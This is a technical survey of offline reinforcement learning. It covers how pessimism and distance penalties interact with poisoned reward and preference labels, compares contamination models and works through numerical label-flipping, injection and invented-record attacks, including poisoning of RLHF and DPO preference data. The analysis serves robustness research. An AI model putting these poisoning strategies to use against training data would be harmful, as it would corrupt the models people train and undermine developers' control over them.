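# When conservatism protects against poisoned reward labels and when it does not

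## Learning from recorded data, and what conservatism means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from rewards, numbers that score the result of each step. Usually, the algorithm acts, observes the reward and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns only from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's treatment histories or the logs of a fleet of cars. Using existing records avoids trial and error on patients or road users, which could harm them.

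An offline learner (an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset and collects no new data) cannot test a guess by trying it out. Most methods are therefore conservative, or pessimistic, meaning that they avoid behaviour that appears rarely or never in the records. This caution addresses missing data, but its effect on false data is less clear. Suppose that an attacker has changed some of the recorded scores, or reversed some of the judgements in which people said which of two answers they preferred. A learner that relies only on what its data cover is then relying partly on what the attacker wrote. Caution still protects the learner when every behaviour the records cover is harmless, but with other datasets the attacker can still choose among the covered behaviours.

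### The basic terms

The usual model is the Markov decision process. The environment is in some state s, the algorithm takes an action a, a reward r(s, a) follows, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

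J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same sum for a run that starts with action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Two simpler cases will recur. A bandit has a single state, and its actions are called arms. In a contextual bandit, the state varies but each run ends after one action, as when a language model receives a prompt and returns one response.

An offline dataset is a list of records (s, a, r, s′). In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, Jiang and Xie (2025) treat the records as independent draws. A data-collecting policy π_D, or a mixture of several, produces each pair (s, a) with probability μ(s, a), and the environment supplies the reward and the next state. The data support is the set of pairs with μ(s, a) > 0. Because the support depends on how the data are generated, a pair can be in it and still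 be absent from a small dataset. Coverage is the degree to which the data represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Theorists judge a learned policy by its suboptimality, which is the true value of a comparison policy, often the best one, minus the true value of the learned policy.

### Why rarely seen actions look too good

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give a bandit example. The best arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and every other arm gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The dataset holds many records of the best arm and very few of the rest, and one poor arm appears only once, with a reward of 1. An algorithm that picks the arm with the highest average reward therefore picks the poor arm, whose average is 1, over the best arm, whose average is 1/2. Larger datasets do not remove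 the problem. For any dataset size of 500 records or more, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a bandit in which the best arm makes up more than nine tenths of the data and the highest-average rule still loses close to 0.3 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Selection causes this overestimation. Estimates based on few records are noisy, so some are too high, and taking the maximum picks those out.

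This problem is worse in tasks with many steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, fits Q(s, a) to the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′, including those the data-collecting policy never took. The records carry no information about those actions, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If the value of one of them is overestimated, the error enters the target and spreads to the values of earlier states. An online algorithm would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline algorithm has no new data to correct it with. This is commonly called extrapolation error, the term Fujimoto and Gu (2021) use in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

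### A penalty for scarce records

The most direct remedy is to rank the arms by a lower confidence bound, a value that the true mean very probably exceeds, instead of by the average. In the version of Rashidinejad and colleagues each arm a receives the score

score(a) = r̂(a) − b(a), with b(a) = √( log(2k/δ) / (2n(a)) )

where r̂(a) is the average recorded reward, n(a) the number of records of that arm, k the number of arms and δ the accepted probability of error. An arm with no records receives an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The penalty shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many records halve it. Take two arms and δ = 0.01. With 1,000 records the good arm scores 0.5 − 0.055 = 0.445. The poor arm with its one lucky record scores 1 − 1.73 = −0.73, and the algorithm leaves it alone.

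If the records are honest, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that every arm's average is within b(a) of its true mean r(a), except with probability δ. The chosen arm's true mean is then at least its score, which is at least the score of any other arm a because the algorithm picks the highest. The score of a is at least r(a) − 2b(a), so the loss relative to a is at most 2b(a). This bound depends only on how many records arm a has, so gaps in the data about other arms don't weaken it.

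To extend this beyond bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how well the data cover a policy π by a number C^π, the smallest constant for which

d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C^π for every s and a,

where d^π(s, a) is the discounted share of its time that π spends on the pair. If the data come from π itself, C^π equals 1. If π visits a pair outside the support, C^π is infinite. Single-policy coverage means that C^π is finite for the one policy that serves as the comparison. In a bandit with N records, the lower-confidence-bound rule then has a suboptimality of order √(C^π log(Nk)/N) at most, and this holds against any covered policy, not only the best one. An algorithm without the penalty needs the data to cover all policies at once. That can be out of reach: Jiang and Xie describe a decision tree with A actions and H steps in which the largest coefficient is at least A^H, however one collects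 the data. Ten actions and six steps already give a million.

When there are several steps, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) works backwards from the last one, and at each step it subtracts b(s, a) from every estimate before taking the maximum. Its suboptimality is at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along the comparison policy's path. In small problems the penalty is again of order 1/√n(s, a). But when states are images or text, the same state hardly ever appears twice, and Jiang and Xie note that error bars for single predictions are hard to obtain outside linear models. Most practical methods replace the count with something easier to compute.

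### Lowering values and staying close to the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, puts the caution into the fitting of the Q-values. In its common form it minimises

α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_D) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

The second part is ordinary Q-learning. The logarithm in the first part is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, and a_D is an action drawn from the data. Minimising the first part pushes down the highest values and pushes up the values of recorded actions. An earlier variant in the same derivation only pushed values down, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes it as too conservative.

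Kumar and colleagues prove that, with α large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy lies below its true value. The size of the gap shows what kind of caution this is. Leaving sampling error aside, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies it with a χ² divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

Σₐ ( π(a|s) − π_D(a|s) )² / π_D(a|s)

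The penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL) is zero when the learned policy matches the policy that collected the data, and it grows as the two policies diverge. So although CQL penalizes value estimates, its effect is to penalize the learned policy for departing from the data-collecting policy.

Fujimoto and Gu charge for distance openly. Their method, TD3+BC, takes an existing online algorithm (TD3) and adds a term for behaviour cloning, the plain imitation of recorded actions. The policy maximises the average over the dataset of

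w · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and π(s) the action that the policy would take. The weight w is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values in the data. Without that division the balance between reward and imitation would shift with the units of the reward. On fifteen standard simulated-robot datasets the method reached a total score of 979, against 764 for CQL and 595 for imitation alone, so a crude closeness term can go a long way on honest data.

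### Learning from preferences

For language models there is usually no reward to record. People compare two responses instead, and a preference pair consists of the two responses (or two longer trajectories) with a label saying which one is preferred. The Bradley-Terry model connects such labels to a hidden reward. For a prompt x and responses y and y′,

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

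A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the two main ways of using these labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model r̂, choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. It then looks for the policy that maximises

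E[ r̂(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, and β sets its price.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β). One can turn this round and write the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt that term cancels. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss on the policy itself, for a preferred response y and a rejected response y′:

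−log σ( β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) )

The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured from where the reference policy had them.

Unlike a confidence bound, the KL penalty depends on the reference policy rather than on the number of preference pairs. A response that the reference policy often produces is not penalized, even if no one has ever compared it with another response.

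### Limiting support and limiting distance

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes these methods by their constraints. A density constraint requires some divergence between π and π_D to stay below a bound, and the paper places CQL and TD3+BC in this group. A support constraint requires only that each chosen action have a probability under π_D above a small threshold. BCQ, BEAR and SPOT belong to this group. A sample constraint is stricter than a support constraint because it builds value targets only from actions that occur in the dataset. An ideal support constraint adds no restriction inside the support (*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), so the policy may take whichever covered action has the highest estimated value.

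The lower confidence bound is closer to the support group. Its penalty depends on the absolute number of records, so an action with 10,000 records carries almost no penalty even if it makes up a thousandth of the data. A distance penalty would still pull the policy away from that action.

Staying close to the recorded actions does not guarantee staying within their support either. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle by steering fully left (−1) and half by steering fully right (+1), the squared-distance term in TD3+BC is smallest on average at 0, straight ahead, which no driver chose. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced SPOT, argues more generally that divergence penalties can mismatch the support and so fail to exclude unseen actions. In principle, the KL penalty does exclude them, because it becomes infinite when π gives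 weight to a response that π_ref never produces. But language models give every possible response some positive probability, so the penalty does not rule out any response.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put the two kinds of limit on one scale, which makes it possible to compare what they cost an attacker. In their framework the learned policy is proportional, within the support, to

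exp( Q(s, a)/τ ) · π_D(a|s)^(λ/τ)

with a temperature τ and a setting λ. At λ = 0 this is a pure support constraint, at λ = τ it is the KL penalty, and at much larger λ it approaches imitation. Consider a state where the data-collecting policy takes action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time. For the learned policy to take both equally often, B needs no advantage in estimated value at λ = 0, an advantage of 4.6τ at λ = τ, and one of 9.2τ at λ = 2τ. So distance raises the price of a rare action, but only with the logarithm of its rarity. In RLHF, a reward margin of about 14β makes up for a response being a million times less likely under the reference policy. Jiang and Xie call the logarithm a very weak regulariser for this reason, and add that recent work on language models found such terms insufficient on their own.

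Unlike a support constraint, a strict bound on distance from π_D caps how much better or worse than π_D a policy can be. Mao and colleagues prove that a policy within a KL divergence of 2κ from π_D can exceed the value of π_D by at most 2R√κ/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. Applying the same inequality to the reversed reward shows that the policy cannot fall below the value of π_D by more than this amount, whatever labels it learned from. Designers tend to loosen the bound because it limits improvement as much as harm.

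### Scarce records and false records

None of these penalties depends on whether a reward label is true. In the confidence bound, n(a) counts falsified and honest records alike. If the poor arm in the two-arm example now has 100 records, 25 of them with reward 1, its score is 0.25 − 0.173 = 0.077, far below the good arm's 0.445. An attacker who rewrites 37 of its zeros as ones raises the average to 0.62 and the score to 0.447, so the algorithm switches to the poor arm. This changes 3.4% of the 1,100 records and leaves the penalty at 0.173. An attacker who can only add records needs 77 new ones with reward 1 to cause the same switch. The penalty then falls to 0.130 because the poor arm has more records.

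The proof fails at its first step if the recorded rewards do not come from the true reward distribution, because Hoeffding's inequality then no longer keeps their average near the true mean. The score is therefore no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true mean. The distance penalties do not correct for this, because rewriting a reward does not change the recorded actions, the data-collecting policy or the reference policy. The policy that the attacker favours is no further from the data than before.

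How much this matters depends on what the support contains. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) often obtained good policies from entirely wrong rewards, on datasets where a policy could do well mostly by staying inside the support. Where the support contains both good and bad behaviour, a penalty has to allow for false records as well as scarce ones, and the data do not show how many records are false. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) build such a penalty in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and their algorithm takes the fraction of corrupted records, ε, as an input. Ordinary pessimism has no such input. Its penalty measures how scarce the records are, so a false record lowers it as much as a true one.

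## What the attacker may change: models of contamination

The contamination level ε limits how many records an attacker may corrupt. The harm also depends on whether the attacker chooses the records, sees them beforehand, and may change actions as well as rewards, so two papers that assume 1% of the data are false can describe attackers of very different power.

A small dataset helps to compare the contamination models. It holds 10,000 records of two actions, with rewards of 0 or 1. Action A has 9,800 records and a mean reward of 0.6. Action B has 200 records and a true mean of 0.4, so 80 of its rewards are ones. The learner ranks the actions by the lower confidence bound from the previous section, with k = 2 and δ = 0.05. The penalty is √(log 80 / (2n)), which is 0.015 for A and 0.105 for B. On uncorrupted data, A scores 0.585 and B scores 0.295, so the learner correctly picks A.

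### Mixing in false records or replacing chosen ones

The basic models come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive some bad data. In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each record comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a distribution Q of the attacker's choosing:

(1 − ε)P + εQ

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the attacker fixes Q without seeing the sample and can only add false records. The number of false records is random and averages εN in a dataset of N records, but *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that it has no set upper limit. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) use this sampling form in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* for environments that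 react to the learner's policy.

A stronger attacker shifts the distribution by at most ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions). This attacker can remove honest records as well as add false ones.

In the stronger model that Diakonikolas and Kane call strong contamination, the attacker inspects all N honest records and replaces up to εN of them with anything. Zhang and colleagues assume this for records (s, a, r, s′). Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume it for preference pairs, where the attacker may alter the labels, the trajectories or both. Both papers call their model Huber contamination. The name is misleading, so in this literature it is safer to go by a paper's definition. Huber's attacker can neither look at the sample first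 nor remove anything from it, two differences that *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) singles out.

The two-action dataset shows how much the difference can matter. With ε = 1%, a replacing attacker can turn 100 of B's 120 zeros into ones, which raises B's average to 180/200 = 0.9. Huber's attacker can at best make every false record a B with reward 1. This adds about 100 ones to about 198 honest B records but removes none of their zeros, so B's average rises only to 0.60. B's score is then 0.52, and the learner still picks A.

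### One per cent of the data, half of one action

After the replacement attack, B's score is 0.9 − 0.105, or about 0.80, while A's is still about 0.59. Ordinary pessimism now picks B and earns 0.4 per choice instead of 0.6. Changing 58 rewards is enough to cause this, so the attacker does not need the full budget.

The same budget can hide a good action. Suppose that B's true mean is 0.9 and the attacker turns 100 of its 180 ones into zeros. B's average falls to 0.4 and its score to 0.295, so the learner picks A and loses 0.3 per choice. The penalty for scarce records makes this attack easier because it already counts against B. Hiding B takes 43 changes with the penalty and 61 without it.

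The data cannot distinguish these cases from ones with honest labels. A count of 180 ones in 200 records is equally consistent with honest labels and a true mean of 0.9 for B, and with poisoned labels and a true mean of 0.4. Any rule that picks B in the honest case therefore also picks it in the poisoned one. Enlarging the penalty to allow for 100 false records would put A first again, but it would also do so when B's mean really is 0.9.

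If each action instead has 5,000 records, changing 100 of B's zeros to ones lifts its average from 0.40 to 0.42. Both penalties are 0.021, so A leads 0.579 to 0.399. The attacker would have to change 1,001 rewards, about a tenth of the data, to reverse the order.

| Fewest false records that change the learner's choice | To promote B (true mean 0.4) | To hide B (true mean 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing rewards, learner ranks by plain averages | 41 | 61 |
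| Changing rewards, learner ranks by lower bounds | 58 | 43 |
| Adding records of B, learner ranks by lower bounds | 157 | 67 |
| Changing rewards, lower bounds, 5,000 records per action | 1,001 | 1,501 |

The effect on B depends on its local contamination, the corrupted fraction of the records for that action. If an action makes up a share ν of the data, an attacker who uses the whole budget on it can raise its local contamination to ε/ν. For B this is 0.01/0.02, or 50%, and in the balanced dataset it is 2%. If an action's share is below ε, the attacker can rewrite all its records. Zhang and colleagues point out that among d state-action pairs at least one has a share of 1/d or less, so local contamination can reach dε. When the states are images or prompts, almost every pair is this rare.

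An attacker can concentrate the corruption only by choosing which records to corrupt. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression in which each record is instead marked at random with probability η. The attacker knows everything else about the problem and may write any response into the marked records. As the data grow, the typical prediction error still falls to about ησ√log(1/η), where σ is the size of the honest noise. This limit does not depend on the range R of the true responses.

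If the attacker may choose the η fraction, every algorithm fails in a simple case. The input is 0 in most records and 1 in a fraction η of them, and the response is the input times an unknown slope, either R or −R. Only the records with input 1 carry information about the slope, and the attacker corrupts all of them. The mean squared error is then at least of order ηR². Chen and colleagues prove that algorithms also fail this way when the attacker gets random records but may change their inputs, because the attacker can turn a record with input 0 into a false record with input 1. In the two-action dataset, selecting each record with probability 1% gives the attacker about two of B's records. If the attacker may rewrite only the rewards of the selected records, B's average rises to about 0.41.

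A limit on the average rate of corruption therefore constrains the attacker much less than the same limit at every input. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression with uncorrupted, normally distributed inputs. If the attacker falsifies responses at a rate of at most ε at every input, some estimator's error goes to zero as the amount of data grows, even if ε stays constant, provided it is small. If only the average rate is limited to ε, an error of order σε remains no matter how much data there is.

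The gain is modest in practice. The error shrinks only with the square root of a logarithm of the sample size, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give formal evidence that no fast algorithm achieves it. Their estimator also relies on unusually large inputs, where the signal stands out from the corruption. A bandit has no such inputs, so a 1% limit on each action still lets the attacker move each average by 0.01, although it rules out the jump from 0.4 to 0.9.

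### Limits on the size of reward changes

In many papers, the attacker can change only the rewards. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) argues that this is the realistic case, because rewards often come from outsiders while the learner supplies the states. In preference training, for example, the developer writes the prompts and other people judge the answers.

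With rewards of 0 or 1, a count of changed records is a sensible budget. If the attacker may write any number, it is not. Replacing a single zero of B by 58 would promote B, although a simple range check would catch it. Xu and colleagues therefore limit the size of the changes Δᵢ in two ways:

|Δᵢ| ≤ M for every record i, and Σ |Δᵢ| ≤ C

The attack that turned 100 zeros into ones has M = 1 and C = 100.

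An attacker limited to a total change of C can apply all of it to one action. If that action has n(a) records, its average moves by C/n(a), so rare actions remain exposed. If the limit is instead a change of at most M to each reward, no action's average can move by more than M. With M = 0.1, the attacker can raise B's score to at most 0.395 and lower A's to no less than 0.485, even by altering all 10,000 rewards. In a task with many steps, such an attack changes the apparent value of any policy by at most M/(1 − γ).

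*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also adds up the amounts of corruption, but includes false transitions. For each step of each episode, it measures how much the attack changes the sum of the reward and the expected value of the next state. The total corruption ζ is the sum of the absolute values of these changes over all episodes and steps. The idea comes from work on corrupted bandits, where ζ is the sum of the reward changes. With values between 0 and 1, n episodes and H steps per episode, an ε fraction of corrupted steps corresponds to ζ = εnH. The attack on B has ζ = 100, and so does an attack that shifts all 10,000 rewards by 0.01.

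Ye and colleagues also assume that the attacker acts earlier, while the data are being collected, so a false next state changes the rest of the episode. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker edits a finished dataset. Ye and colleagues treat the fixed-fraction model as a special case of their own, but they acknowledge this difference in timing.

Experiments often use a weaker attack than the theory allows. Xu and colleagues note that papers on robust offline learning commonly flip the signs of randomly chosen rewards. This spreads the corruption evenly over the actions, so local contamination stays near the global level. A method that passes this test may still fail against 100 well-chosen changes.

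At the other extreme, Li and colleagues replace the entire reward function, giving every record a reward that is zero, random or the negative of the true one. They leave states, actions and transitions unchanged. There is no corruption budget, so the dataset may contain no true rewards.

### False preferences

Preference labels can be wrong by accident. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips independently with the same probability ε, which is below 1/2 and known to the learner. If L is the DPO loss of a preference pair, they train on

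[ (1 − ε) · L(label as recorded) − ε · L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the loss on the clean label. With good coverage, a policy with d parameters trained on n pairs has suboptimality of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. Noise of this kind means that learning takes more pairs, but it leaves no permanent error. At a flip rate of 40%, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 5, which 25 times as many pairs would offset.

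Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who chooses which preference labels to flip so that DPO learns a target policy. The attacker either uses as few flips as possible or has a budget of K flips. The dataset's size, prompts and responses stay the same.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 preference pairs compare the same two responses, y and y′, and that y wins 150 times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated reward difference is log(150/50) = 1.10 in favour of y. Random flips at a rate of 1% reduce it to about 1.07. An attacker who flips 100 of the 150 wins also changes 1% of all labels, but this turns the estimate into −1.10. Correcting for random noise with ε set to 1% treats about two of the 200 labels as false and moves the estimate slightly further in the wrong direction, to −1.13.

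Nika and colleagues study injection, in which the attacker adds preference pairs to an existing dataset or writes the whole dataset. They measure the size of the attack by the number of pairs added. They assume that the attacker knows the environment fully and can find two responses that differ by any desired amount in the features the learner uses, which is generous to the attacker when the responses are real text.

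Neither label flipping nor injection is a special case of the other. An attacker who can only inject data cannot remove the 150 honest wins for y, so moving the estimate from 1.10 to −1.10 requires adding 400 wins for y′. But Yang and colleagues stress that injection, unlike label flipping, can introduce responses that no one had compared.

### Which guarantees carry over

A guarantee against one attacker also holds against any weaker attacker, and an impossibility proof also holds for any stronger one. For example, Zhang and colleagues prove their lower bound for an attacker who changes only rewards and knows how the data are generated but has not seen them, so the bound also applies to attackers who can inspect and replace whole records.

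*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes that an attacker who inspects the records and then replaces some can imitate one who inspects them and only adds or only deletes. To imitate Huber's mixture, the attacker must be able to replace slightly more than a fraction ε of the records, because the number of false records in the mixture varies. With 10,000 records and ε = 1%, the mixture produces 100 false records on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. A guarantee against replacing 1.3% of the records therefore covers the mixture with a probability above 99%. A guarantee against the mixture does not imply one against replacement, since the learner in the two-action example withstands a 1% mixture but not a 1% replacement.

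How much the attacker gains by looking at the data first depends on the task. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* sets out to show that the attacker gains almost nothing when the task is to decide between two distributions. For testing whether a mean is zero, *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations between attackers who look first and those who do not. In the two-action example, looking first adds little. An attacker who knows only that B makes up 2% of the data can plan to turn five out of every six of B's zeros into ones, which shifts the distribution by 1% in total variation.

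For preferences, a guarantee against an attacker who replaces whole pairs also covers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, and with a margin it covers random flips. A guarantee that assumes random flips covers neither replaced pairs nor chosen flips. Similarly, a bound in terms of the total corruption ζ also applies when an attacker changes a fixed fraction of bounded rewards, but a bound in terms of that fraction does not apply when an attacker shifts every reward slightly.

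The broadest guarantee about rewards is one that holds for every possible reward function. Xu and colleagues treat a dataset with rewritten rewards as if it came from an environment with a different reward function but the same distribution of states and actions, so such a guarantee covers reward poisoning of any size, apart from sampling error.

It does not cover attackers who add or replace whole records, because such attackers can change which behaviour appears to be supported. Suppose the two-action problem has a third action, C, which nobody has taken. Ordinary pessimism rejects C on the honest data. Fourteen invented records of C with reward 1 give it a score of 0.587, just above A's 0.584 (the penalties now use k = 3), and the learner switches to C. Even Huber's attacker, the weakest of those who add records, would usually manage this with ε = 0.2%.

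## When staying within the data protects against any reward

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. On a dataset of mediocre hopper runs, an offline learner called ATAC scored 84.8, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. When Li and colleagues replaced every reward with its negative, so that the labels penalised both staying upright and moving forward, ATAC scored 91.5. Plain imitation of the data scored 53.3, so ATAC was doing more than copying.

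Since every label was wrong, the useful information must have come from the rest of the dataset. Li and colleagues explain the result by how the algorithm interacts with the data. Pessimism keeps the policy within the data support, which they call the survival instinct. Policies that stay within this dataset's support also happen to perform well, which they call positive data bias.

### Pessimism as a constraint

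Let r be the true reward, with values between 0 and 1, and r̃ the reward that the attacker wrote, which may be any function with values between −1 and 1. States, actions and transitions stay as they were. Define a cost c(s, a) that is 1 if the pair lies outside the data support and 0 if it lies inside. Write J_r̃(π) for the value of a policy under the false reward and J_c(π) for the discounted number of steps it takes outside the support. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem, although its code contains no such constraint:

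maximise J_r̃(π) subject to J_c(π) = 0

The proof starts from the fact that the data determine the reward only on the support, so infinitely many reward functions fit the dataset equally well. Li and colleagues call a learner admissible at level W if its policy does almost as well as any covered policy under every reward function that equals r̃ on the support and lies between −W and 1 elsewhere. One of these functions is r̃ − λc, which subtracts λ for every step outside the support. Here λ can be as large as W − 1, and a larger W means more pessimism.

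Now compare the learned policy π̂ with π†, the best policy under r̃ among those that never leave the support. Since π† never pays the charge, admissibility gives

J_r̃(π̂) − λ J_c(π̂) ≥ J_r̃(π†) − E

where E is an estimation error that shrinks as the dataset grows. The charge cannot be negative, so π̂ collects at least as much false reward as π†, up to E. The false values of two policies can also differ by at most 2/(1 − γ), and therefore

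J_c(π̂) ≤ ( 2/(1 − γ) + E ) / λ

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 20,000, the learned policy takes at most 0.01 + E/λ discounted steps outside the support. This argument is simplified; the published proof replaces the worst-case difference of 2/(1 − γ) with a quantity that can be smaller.

More pessimism requires more data for the same guarantee. For MOReL, a learner that first builds a model of the environment, the bound on E grows in proportion to W and falls only with the fourth root of the number of records. Ten times as much pessimism therefore requires 10,000 times as many records, although Li and colleagues did not try to make their bounds tight.

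They show admissibility for nine algorithms, though they only outline the proof for one of them (MOPO). The nine include ATAC and the multi-step version of Rashidinejad and colleagues' lower confidence bound, but not CQL. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) supports the same conclusion by showing that the standard pessimistic update in methods such as BCQ and BEAR is equivalent to giving the lowest possible reward to every state-action pair absent from the dataset.

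### Positive data bias

Nothing so far guarantees that the learned policy is any good under the true reward. Whether it is depends on which policies can stay within the data's support.

For a false reward r̃ and a small slack ρ, consider all policies that come within ρ of the best constrained value and whose J_c is at most ρ. A data distribution is 1/g-positively biased for a class of false rewards if, for every r̃ in the class, every ρ ≥ 0 and every such policy π,

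J_r(π*) − J_r(π) ≤ g + O(ρ)

where π* is the best policy under the true reward. In words, a learner that solves the constrained problem with any false reward from the class loses at most about g in true value. A small g means a strong bias, and g = 0 counts as an infinite one.

A dataset's bias depends on the class of rewards considered. If the class contains only rewards that rank policies as the true one does, every dataset that covers the best policy has infinite bias. If each false reward differs from the true one by at most x on the support, the loss is at most 2x/(1 − γ). But an attacker with no budget limit can pick any reward function with values between −1 and 1, including zero everywhere. Under a zero reward, all policies that stay within the support are equally good, so the learner may end up with any of them. Against this attacker, the definition therefore requires all of them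 to be nearly optimal under the true reward.

### The theorem

The theorem requires the false rewards to lie between −1 and 1, the data to cover both π* and π†, and the data distribution to be 1/g-positively biased. It also has a technical condition on K(ρ), the extra false reward that a policy could collect if allowed ρ discounted steps outside the support. K(ρ) must have an upper limit K_max and must go to zero as ρ does.

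If the learner is admissible at level K_max/ρ + 2, then for any reward in the class, with high probability,

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ g + O(ι), with ι = ρ + K(ρ) + a term that vanishes as the data grow

The discounted probability that the policy has left the support is also at most ι. This bound guarantees that if the data contain only safe states, the learned policy rarely enters an unsafe one, whatever the reward labels are.

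In tasks with a fixed number of steps H, the technical condition always holds, because K(ρ) is at most (2H + 1)ρ. For example, if H = 20 and ρ = 0.001, ι is 0.042 before the data term, so the policy leaves the support in at most about 4% of episodes. The required level of pessimism is 40,002, while the task's total reward is at most 20.

The theorem holds at any contamination level, even if the attacker rewrites every reward, so the learner doesn't need to estimate how many are false. Li and colleagues call offline learning doubly robust because it works if either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias.

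### Failures that end early

A small grid world shows where the bias can come from. The robot has to reach a key within 20 steps and avoid lava. The key gives a reward of 1, lava gives −1, and every other step before the key gives −0.01. Of the 500 recorded episodes, 100 follow the same optimal path to the key, and 400 follow another path into the lava. An episode ends when the robot touches lava, but if the robot reaches the key, it stays there and the recording continues to the last step.

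Imitation takes the most common action in each state, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) reaches the key and gets a return of 0.92, the highest possible, whether the rewards are true, zero, random or negated.

Under the negated reward, lava is worth 1 and the key −1. But the dataset contains no actions after the robot touches the lava, and PEVI gives states with no recorded actions a very low default value. If that default is −20, the path into the lava is worth about −19 and the path to the key −0.92, ignoring the smaller penalties for scarce records. The attacker changed only the rewards, so the recordings of failures still stop early and the learner still picks the key.

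Li and colleagues say data has a length bias when longer recordings are closer to optimal. This can happen without any plan to protect the data. Li, Misra and colleagues point out on the paper's companion web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, that people often stop and reset a robot that is making no progress, or step in before it does damage.

For tasks with H steps, the formal condition is that every full-length recording has a true return within g of the best. A policy that survives for all H steps should then also lose at most g. The proof assumes that the data could contain any sequence of supported steps, which is true if a single policy collected the data.

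With several data-collecting policies, the condition is not enough. Suppose policy A earns 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing for ten, while policy B earns nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step for ten. Both pass through the same state halfway. Every recording has a return of 10. The best policy follows A to the shared state and then B, earning 20, so the condition holds with g = 10. But a false reward can make the learner follow B to that state and then A. Every step the learner takes is in the data, yet it earns 0, a loss of 20 compared with the best policy.

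### Data from an optimal policy

Length does not matter if an optimal policy collected the data. For any policy π, the loss can be written as an average over the state-action pairs that π visits:

(1 − γ) ( J_r(π*) − J_r(π) ) = average of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Each bracket is the value lost by taking action a in state s instead of an optimal action. Every bracket is zero on the support of an optimal policy, so a policy that stays within that support loses nothing, whatever reward function it is trained on. If the data come from a deterministic expert who is slightly worse than optimal, a policy that stays within the data loses only as much as the expert does.

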